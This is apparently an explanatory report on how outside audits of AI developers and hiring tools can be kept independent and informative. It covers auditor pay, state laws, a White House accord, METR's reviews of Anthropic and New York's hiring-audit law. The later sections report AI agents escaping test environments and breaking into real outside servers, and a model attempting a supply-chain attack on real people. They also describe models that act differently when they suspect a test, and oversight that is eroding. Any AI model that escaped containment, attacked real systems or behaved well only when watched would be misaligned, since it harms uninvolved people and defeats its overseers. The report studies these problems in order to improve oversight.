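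The rules on jobs have a large gap, because a lead auditor can ask a developer for a job as soon as she has signed a favourable report on it. She is not allowed to raise the subject earlier, but the prospect of a job could still sway her if she knows that developers pay twice her salary. Earlier versions of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for the auditee for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature dropped that clause. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods both for auditors who join developers and for developers' staff who become auditors.

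California's protection for whistleblowers inside audit firms is short but may prove important. It bars registered auditors from punishing an employee who reports a breach of the law to the state. When a partner softens a finding to please a client, a junior colleague may be the only witness who does not work for the client. The agency that runs the register might also be able to issue a regulation banning fees that depend on an audit's result, without waiting for a new statute.

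The two sets of rules will seldom apply to the same audit. AB 1405 covers only audits of compliance with "state law", presumably California's. If so, a developer's yearly audit under the Illinois law would be subject only to the shorter Illinois list and any rules imposed by the auditor's own profession.

Neither state's law addresses the auditor's incentive to keep a client's business. Illinois forbids a developer to make the auditor's payment depend on the result, but the developer can still hire someone else the next year. For the auditor in the earlier example, the prospect of losing Larch was worth $80,000, which works much like a bonus for a favourable report.

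### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a two-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
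2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is a sensible structure, and banks and listed companies use something similar. But the third layer relies on independent assessors, and as Desai points out, the accord does not define what independence requires, who qualifies as an assessor or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai has a commercial interest in stricter definitions, but the gap is real. A developer could hire a firm that designed its controls, or one whose partners own shares in the developer, without breaking any stated condition. Illinois would at least forbid the audit firm itself from owning shares in the developer.

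The December follow-up did not add a definition. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". This wording omits "independent" and describes a different job. Monitoring model safety is a continuing task that the company's own staff might do, whereas the accord asks an outsider to judge whether the company's controls work. The White House may not have intended any change, but a developer that wanted to hire a friendly consultant could cite the newer wording.

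The order of the deadlines creates another difficulty. According to Stan, each company must hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 but has until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for its controls. In January, a developer could therefore have an auditor under contract before it has finished the standards she will audit against. It would be natural to ask her for advice, and if she gave it, she would later be judging controls against standards she had helped write.

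The board committee could prevent some of this. In American listed companies, a committee of independent directors must appoint the financial auditor and set her pay, so the managers whose work she examines don't control either. Mascellino writes that under the accord the committee receives the auditor's reports, but does not mention the committee choosing her. The committee's first meeting to review compliance is due a month after the hiring deadline, and the companies have promised only to "aim" for it.

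The accord has the advantage of applying a year before the first Illinois audits can begin, and it covers developers regardless of their models' compute. Its signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they could still adopt a common definition of independence, but the companies being audited would then be writing the rules for their auditors. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, which suggests that the administration would not object to this arrangement.

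### Other ways to choose and pay

Brundage and colleagues want safeguards for when the audited company pays, including compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and standard contract terms that would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also say people should "urgently" explore other payment models. The four main alternatives each weaken a different source of dependence.

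**A regulator assigns the auditor.** Because the developer doesn't choose the auditor, the auditor has no reason to please it in the hope of being hired again. South Korea has used a version of this for financial audits under a reform that took effect in 2018. A listed company generally chooses its auditor for six years, and the regulator then assigns one for the next three. Companies have complained that assigned auditors charge more, as one would expect when the client cannot go elsewhere.

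Assignment also gives power to the official who makes it. A government could send a lenient auditor to a developer it favours and a harsh one to a developer that criticises it. A lottery among qualified firms avoids this if there are enough of them. If only two firms can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, each knows that it will soon draw the same developer again. Developers would also have to give auditors they had not chosen access to their most sensitive systems, so they would need a right to object to an auditor who worked for a rival.

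Taking the choice of auditor away from the company can also be politically difficult. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top marks to bad mortgage securities, and the issuers of those securities had chosen and paid the agencies. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign agencies to issuers, but the final law required a study instead.

**All developers pay into a common pool.** Suppose ten developers with a combined revenue of $200 billion need audits that cost $5 million each. A levy of 0.025% of revenue would raise the $50 million. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay $125,000 instead of $5 million, or 1% of its revenue. This would make it easier to extend compulsory audits to smaller developers.

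A pool alone does not stop a developer from shopping around. If Larch could still choose its auditor and bill the pool, it would have the same reason to choose a lenient one and less reason to care about the price. Someone other than the developer therefore has to assign the auditor. Somebody must also set the fees, because good firms will leave if they are too low and developers will pay for waste if they are too high. The largest contributors would probably lobby to keep the budget small.

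A company's insurer could hire the auditor. Since the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has inspected the boilers it insures because its own money is at stake. After Enron's collapse, the accounting scholar Joshua Ronen proposed that companies insure themselves against errors in their accounts and let the insurer appoint the auditor.

An insurer's incentive to pay for testing is limited by the size of the policy. If its payout is capped at $500 million, it loses the same amount in an accident that costs $500 million as in one that costs $50 billion, so it has no financial reason to pay for extra tests that would prevent only the larger accident. Developers bear the cost of testing through their premiums. Larch's rejected applicants would seldom sue, so its insurer might reasonably conclude that the tool's unfairness was unlikely to cost it much.

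**The law can make companies change auditors.** The EU requires banks, insurers and listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years, though member countries can allow longer. Rotation limits how much future business an auditor can lose by displeasing a client. In the Larch example, a non-renewable three-year term would reduce the profit at stake from nine years' worth to at most two. The factory study also supports sending different people, since auditors who had already been to a factory reported fewer violations there.

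But when a company rotates auditors, each new firm needs time to learn how the company works. When the Government Accountability Office studied mandatory rotation in *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), most large accounting firms estimated that the first year of an audit would cost over 20% more than later years. The firms had an interest in keeping their clients, but it is plausible that first-year audits cost more, and a frontier developer's systems may be harder to learn than a bank's. Rotation also still lets the company choose its auditor, so it could go from one lenient firm to the next.

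These options work better together. For frontier developers, a legislature could combine a levy with a lottery among qualified firms, and give each winner a single three-year term. The winner would have time to learn the systems and no reason to please the developer in the hope of a renewal. The Gujarat results suggest adding independent re-checks of any work that can be repeated, because without them a firm with a guaranteed fee could do as little as possible. The same design should be easier to run for hiring tools, since there are many more statisticians than people who can test for dangerous capabilities, and re-checking the ratios costs little.

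### Grading independence

An auditor paid by someone other than the developer could still use software built on the developer's model, or rely on records that the developer could have edited. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore propose a scale that gives each audit three grades, each from 0 to 3.

The first grade depends on who controls the auditor. Self-review gets 0, a second team that reports to the same managers gets 1, and a separate organisation paid by the company it audits gets 2. An auditor gets 3 only if someone other than that company appoints and pays it, and it has enforceable rights of access.

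The second score depends on whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the auditee's, such as the underlying model, the training data or the software that filters its output. An auditor that runs on the same model as the auditee gets 0. A person who repeats a check by hand shares none of these and gets 3 for that check.

The third grade depends on who could have falsified the evidence. An agent's own account of its actions gets 0. Logs that the developer controls get 1, because the agent can't alter them but the developer can. Records get 2 if an outside witness holds a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes, and 3 if secure hardware also prevents anyone from fabricating them.

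The overall grade is the lowest of the three. The table applies the scheme to a hypothetical audit of a developer's coding agent, in which one thing improves at a time.

| Audit | Control | Shared AI | Evidence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hires a firm, which uses the developer's own model to read the developer's logs | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| People at the firm repeat the important checks by hand | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
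| An outside witness also holds fingerprints of the logs | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A regulator also appoints and pays the firm, with enforceable access | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

On this scale, an audit that the auditee pays for can never get the top grade. But changing who pays doesn't affect the overall grade unless the evidence also improves. Legislation that deals only with payment is therefore not enough, because an honest auditor with no ties to the developer can still wrongly pass a system if she relies on doctored logs.

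The grade for shared AI also shows why adding more auditors may not help. If *n* auditors use similar models, and the correlation between their mistakes is *ρ*, their combined opinion is worth

number of independent opinions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the correlation between auditors is 0.5, ten of them are equivalent to 1.8 independent auditors, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes, even though they came from seven model families. By the same formula, the correlation between those judges was about 0.44.

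They calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, with a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would surface only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure deserves more caution because it comes from a mathematical model, not from real audits. The model assumes, among other things, that when the auditing agent is from the same model family as the agent it audits, 90% of its misses are caused by a problem the two share, and that an internal team reports what it finds 60% of the time.

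Taking the lowest grade makes sense where a single weakness can hide a fault, but it gives the same 1 to an audit that is weak in every respect and to one that is excellent except for its logs. Readers would do better to look at all three grades, which the scheme requires the auditor to report.

High grades also don't guarantee that the audit covered enough. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe records of web pages that a recording tool had cut off at its size limit. A fingerprint would have confirmed that nobody had tampered with the records, but they showed only the first part of each page. The scheme therefore requires auditors to state separately what each important record covers and leaves out. If a developer had negotiated a narrow scope, it would at least have to let its auditor disclose that.

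The grades also depend on honest disclosure. An auditor can check her contract to see who pays her, but she may have to take a supplier's word for which model her software uses and what data it was trained on. If the supplier had secretly trained that model on outputs from the developer's model, she could report full separation in good faith and still miss the same faults as the developer's model.

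## How much must an auditor see, and how sure can the conclusion be?

Even an independent auditor can reach the wrong conclusion if the developer shows her too little. Suppose a company claims that its new model won't help anyone grow a dangerous virus, that a monitoring program catches the company's AI agents when they misbehave, and that the safety team can delay a release. The auditor could start testing the first claim with a customer's account, but she would learn almost nothing about the other two that way.

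### What each kind of access can support

An auditor with only a customer's account can prove the first claim false, without the company's cooperation, by getting the model to explain how to grow the virus. Showing that the claim is true is much harder. A refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter that blocks the question before it reaches the model, and the company can change either overnight. The number of attempts also limits how sure she can be. If none of her *n* attempts succeeds, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/*n* of such attempts would succeed. After 3,000 failed attempts, that limit is one in 1,000, so a product that receives a million similar requests a year might still help with a thousand of them.

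Deeper access to the model removes some of the auditor's doubt. The developer can give her a version without filters, let her read the reasoning the model writes before answering, or let her train it further to see whether it still refuses the same requests. Her results then show what the model could do if the safeguards failed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which evaluators could use the companies' most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning.

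To check the claim about monitoring, the auditor needs internal records and needs to know they are complete. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Its staff had found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material to share with METR.

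The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those without finding anything else as serious. This search was far more thorough, and an outsider's request for records had helped show that it was needed. But a Claude model was looking for misconduct by other Claude models, and similar models tend to miss the same faults. An auditor would want people, or an unrelated model, to check a sample of the transcripts Claude reviewed and a sample of the 98% that the first pass didn't flag.

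Staff interviews are the most direct evidence on the claim about the safety team. A written policy may give the team power to delay a release, while its members know that nobody has ever used that power, or that the last person who tried was moved to another department. An auditor should compare their accounts with the dates and minutes of decisions, because people misremember and some will be afraid to speak.

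| Access | A conclusion it can support | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's account | The public product gave dangerous help when asked. | If it refused, a different wording might have worked. |
| The model without its filters, and its reasoning | The model could or could not do a task under the conditions tested. | The test may have been too weak, or the model may act differently in use. |
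| Internal records | The monitoring program caught a certain share of known incidents. | Records may be missing, and nobody may know about other incidents. |
| Staff interviews | Managers understand their authority and describe having used it. | Staff may be mistaken or frightened. |

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues rank audits of frontier developers on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much the auditor has to take on trust.

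At the first level, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. The auditor in the example might test the model for knowledge of viruses but accept the company's word that it will release that same model.

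At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the organisation. She could now compare the monitoring program's records with the incident files and interview the safety team. Brundage and colleagues propose this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor would take even less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At the highest level, she could rule out deception by the company about anything that materially affected her conclusion.

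Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. The difficulty of ruling out a secret model shows why. A developer might have 500,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. An auditor who accounted for 95% of them would still miss 25,000, enough to train a model with 10^26 operations in under four months. To rule that out, the auditor would need a trustworthy record of what every chip was doing, in a form that didn't reveal the company's training methods. Brundage and colleagues want developers, governments and philanthropists to fund research into tools that could do this, and the leading companies to pilot them.

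Each level should also take longer than the one below, because the auditor has to check for herself what she would otherwise have accepted. METR's pilot had a one-month window to assess four companies. Reconciling one large developer's records and interviewing its managers could easily take longer. An audit at the fourth level might never really end, since a company that had been honest so far could still start a secret training run. If a law required AAL-4 today, it would probably result in AAL-2 audits labelled as AAL-4.

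### Secrets

Developers have good reasons to worry about showing outsiders this much. A rival could use a description of a new training method to save months of work, and anyone who stole a copy of the model could remove its safeguards.

Illinois's Act deals with the problem in clauses on access, on-site review and confidentiality. In an on-site review, an auditor reads sensitive material on the developer's premises without taking a copy. A duty of confidentiality lets her read material she may not disclose. Neither restriction has to weaken her conclusion, since accountants regularly see trade secrets and still give firm opinions.

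On-site review of large records is of little use if the auditor can't run her own searches or if the developer decides which files she can see. An auditor who could read Anthropic's 9.2 million flagged transcripts only on a screen in a locked room, at one a minute for eight hours a day, would need about 77 working years.

Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only to a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The rest of the team then has to trust those few, so at least one of them should have the expertise to understand the material. If information is too sensitive to share even this way, an AI system could analyse it and give the auditor a summary. That might work well for counting how many chips a company used for each project. But to judge whether a model is deceptive, the auditor would first have to establish that she could trust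 the AI system writing the summary.

All these arrangements limit what the auditor can take away or repeat. They do not help when a developer refuses to show her something that could change her conclusion. She then has to narrow her opinion or decline to give one.

Redactions in the published report may leave readers poorly informed even when the auditor is well informed. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Illinois lets the developer redact even the copy that officials see, so an official who doubted the auditor's reasoning might have no way to check it.

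### METR's review of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the risks from its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) mainly argues that misalignment, which means a model acting against its developer's intentions, is unlikely to lead to catastrophe. It says the models are unlikely to be able to do serious things unnoticed, and the expected harm from misalignment Anthropic already knows about is low. It also says that severe, pervasive misalignment Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of the remaining risk. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was low, having called it "very low" in its previous report.

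Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR says Anthropic's comments led to minor edits but changed none of the conclusions.

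METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

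The reason for the agreement is more informative than the agreement, and a certificate that recorded only "low risk" would have omitted it. If a model is safe because its training or monitoring works, a somewhat more capable successor may be safe too. But if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous, the argument weakens with each new model, and Anthropic releases new models every few months.

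Even the limited access changed METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside expert who read only the public version would have come away with too favourable an impression.

Someone who reads only a company's account of its own safety can find gaps in the argument, as METR did, but can't find a false statement unless it conflicts with something else in the account. METR's reviewers could not tell from the report whether Anthropic's examples were typical, or whether its staff had overlooked another set of transcripts. Their review deserves trust as an expert opinion on Anthropic's case, assuming Anthropic described the facts honestly.

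An earlier METR review also separated whether the risk is low from whether the company has shown it to be low. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR had some non-public material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. An auditor's report should answer both questions.

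### More access, more redactions

METR soon got much more access. For what it calls a "high-access assessment", Anthropic gave it a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. METR published two documents from the assessment on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

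The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, since publishing a faster way to build powerful models might well add to the danger, but keeping the information from competitors also serves Anthropic's commercial interests.

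METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they must take on trust. Every compulsory audit should give the auditor this right, because the developer is badly placed to judge whether its own redactions matter.

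Deep access did not make the answer certain either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained quite unsure. METR saw a great deal in November, after seeing little in October, but readers could no longer see everything it wrote and had to do without most of the best evidence. Two reviews are too few to establish a pattern, but this trade-off is likely to recur because the most revealing facts about a frontier developer are often its most valuable secrets.

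### Anthropic's terms for evaluators

On 15 October 2026, five days before METR's October review came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" as part of a standing arrangement with outside evaluators. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks.

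Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes. It can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

These terms are far better than those for the October review, which METR had taken on before the announcement. But the November assessment of research acceleration seems to have had less generous terms, because METR reports that Anthropic could redact *any* non-public information in it. An older agreement may explain the difference. Readers of future assessments should check which rule applied, since a report redacted only in "narrow categories" would be very different from one in which Anthropic could redact anything non-public.

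In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Just Security), Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Part of the answer depends on what follows a bad finding. Being able to see and publish is valuable, but it doesn't let METR stop a release. Anthropic itself compares the approach to the way regulators station examiners inside large banks. A bank cannot remove those examiners, because the law gives them access. Anthropic offers access voluntarily, so METR has to consider whether a harsh report might make the next team less welcome.

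Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It also pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, though it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Complete operational independence will be hard to achieve. A researcher who uses the company's laptop, searches with its tools and talks to its employees can see much more than a visitor, but still mostly through systems the company controls.

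### Can employees talk to the evaluator?

Auditors gain little from access to staff who think they might lose their jobs for being candid. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said that an investigation had found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It called their conduct a breach of trust and did not give details.

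The researchers dispute this, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in July in which its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the three researchers' letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

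Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company must be able to discipline someone who passes secrets to people with no right to them, even if the recipient is a well-meaning evaluator. But the researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement on safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same, so the easiest course is to tell METR as little as possible.

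A law or an audit contract could reduce the uncertainty by stating which staff may speak to the auditor without a manager present, what they may show her and who must approve showing her anything else. The developer could not then treat an honest answer to the auditor's question as misconduct, though it could still punish an employee who copied a model onto a private laptop. The auditor should also report any refusal or restriction, so that readers know if the company chose everyone she interviewed.

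### When a model suspects a test

All this access helps an auditor find out how a model behaves during tests. She also wants to know how it will behave afterwards, but test results could be a poor guide to this because a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

Current models very often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and a model that believes it is being tested may still act as it otherwise would. But the evaluators could observe the model without that possibility in its reasoning in only 4% of cases.

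If a model does behave differently when it suspects a test, the result depends on how often it suspects one:

measured rate of bad behaviour = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Here *s* is the share of tests in which the model is suspicious, *a* is how often it misbehaves when suspicious, and *b* is how often it misbehaves otherwise. If a model never misbehaves when suspicious but does 5% of the time otherwise, and *s* is 96%, the test would show misbehaviour in only 0.2% of cases. If the same model were suspicious in just 10% of its ordinary work, it would misbehave there 4.5% of the time, more than 20 times as often. The test would be accurate if the model were equally suspicious in both settings. An auditor therefore needs to measure how often the model is suspicious in each setting and how much suspicion changes its behaviour.

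Safety results often lack an estimate of how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026, on LessWrong) examines Anthropic's published safety results for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An auditor could ask for that estimate before relying on the tests.

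A model may also behave worse when it reasons that it is in a test. During one of the UK institute's own security tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. The model frequently reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

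A model that suspects it is being tested can become reckless as well as careful. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that too readily assumes it is in a simulation will sometimes mistake a real situation for one. Good behaviour in a test the model recognised deserves much less weight.

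The obvious remedy is for auditors to rely more on records of real use, comparing what agents did during ordinary work inside the company with the test results. But this depends on the company being able to spot misconduct in those records, which is also getting harder. Companies usually do this with another AI system that reads the agent's actions and reasoning. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 interviews with experts to set out how the foundations of such oversight were likely to erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had tracked the properties this oversight relies on in the institute's pre-release tests. They reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

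An auditor can conclude that a model behaved acceptably under stated conditions, report the share of tests in which it seemed suspicious, and say which records of real use she checked. She can't yet give reasonable assurance that a frontier model will behave well wherever people use it.

### How long a conclusion lasts

Even if an audit's conclusion is sound, the developer can change the system the next day. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state each finding's assumptions and the conditions under which it remains valid. The finding would lapse automatically if any of these failed.

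A new release is the clearest reason to reopen an audit, but other changes can matter as much. A developer may connect an old model to a payments system, switch off a filter that annoys customers or disband the team that reads the alerts. If the developer alone decides which changes are material, it will be tempted to decide that few are. The auditor should list in the report which changes would reopen the audit, and should be notified automatically whenever the developer changes the model, its safeguards or its permissions.

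Incidents can also undermine an auditor's opinion about the past. The fourth break-in by a Claude model happened in January but came to light only in August, so anyone who had vouched for Anthropic's incident records in the spring would have had to withdraw that opinion. Anthropic also revised an earlier rating of its risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, as a security blog's reading of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), pointed out. It did so after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous material. An auditor who learns of such a gap should reopen every conclusion that relied on the classifier during those months.

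Periodic audits are a crude substitute for triggers like these, but they are easier to write into law. Illinois requires one a year, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would require an assessment of the largest developers at least every six months. If material changes come at random, on average *r* times a year, and an auditor examines the company every *T* years, then on a day chosen at random

chance that nothing material has changed since the last audit = (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *rT*

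For a developer that makes a material change every two months on average, *r* is 6.

| Time between audits | Chance that nothing material has changed |
|---|---|
| One year | 17% |
| Six months | 32% |
| One month | 79% |

This assumes that the auditor finishes and publishes immediately, but METR's November review of models from 15 July appeared sixteen weeks after that date. At the same rate of change, the chance that nothing material had happened in those sixteen weeks would be about one in six.

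Doubling the number of full audits costs about twice as much and still leaves most of the year uncovered. Continuous monitoring works better for things a computer can check, such as whether a filter is running or whether a model's answers to a fixed set of questions have changed, but it is a poor way to detect that a safety team has lost its influence. Brundage and colleagues would combine it with deep periodic assessments of slower-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, and with extra reviews after a major release or serious incident. This combination makes more sense than any single interval, and a legislature could adopt it by keeping the annual audit and adding a short list of events that require another one.

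Resident evaluators can cover some of what automated checks miss. Six researchers working full-time inside one developer provide six person-years of work a year, compared with five from ten specialists doing two three-month assessments. The residents would hear about a reorganisation in the week it happened. They would also get to know the people they were assessing, so, as the clothing-factory study suggests, they should probably rotate every year or two.

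Larch could manage with a much cheaper arrangement. Its auditor could make her opinion lapse if the company retrains the model or if an employer sets a cut-off that fewer than one in ten applicants pass. A small program could recompute the selection ratios each month. When Larch retrained its model on 1 July, the published opinion would be marked as out of date from that day, so an applicant who looked it up in August would know not to rely on it.

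## What happened where outside audits of algorithms became compulsory?

Most laws on AI audits are too new to have results, but two audit requirements have been in force since 2023. New York City requires outside audits of some hiring software, and the European Union requires them of the largest online platforms.

### Whom New York's law covers

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The law took effect in July 2023.

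The city's rules cover a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Two employers could use Larch's tool on the same applicants, and only one would need an audit, because the other treats the score as one of several equal factors. Employers decide for themselves whether the rules cover their use of a tool, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

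For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits in autumn 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The study can't show whether the other 95%, which posted no audit, were breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have an audit it hasn't published. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer's failure to post an audit is lawful. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell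 graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for much longer but did not find many more. They spent hundreds of hours and by November 2024 had found 44 reports, covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although over 98% of those companies reportedly use applicant-tracking software, which often includes some automated screening.

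The trigger is the main cause of this. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts on the law for *Auditing Work*, and some said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition. A duty that applied whenever software scored or ranked applicants would have been harder to avoid, because the vendor's manual would usually show whether the software did so.

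The law did change how some employers hired. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had stopped using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether applicants are better off, since no law makes an employer measure the bias of its human recruiters.

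### The impact ratio

The audits report an *impact ratio*, which compares each group's rate of success with that of the most successful group. If a tool puts forward 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.45, so

impact ratio for women = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90

The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex, which Larch's own requirement does not include. The audit does not cover age or disability.

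Larch's four-fifths requirement uses this ratio with a pass mark of 0.8, which comes from American federal guidelines on employment discrimination. New York adopted the ratio without the pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking the city's audit law, though it might lose a discrimination suit.

For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. If the scores on Larch's tool follow the bell curves described earlier, about 52 of every 100 men and 48 of every 100 women would score above the median, a ratio of 0.91. But at the popular employer that lets through only 5% of applicants, the ratio would be 0.79, and an auditor who followed the city's rules exactly would miss this.

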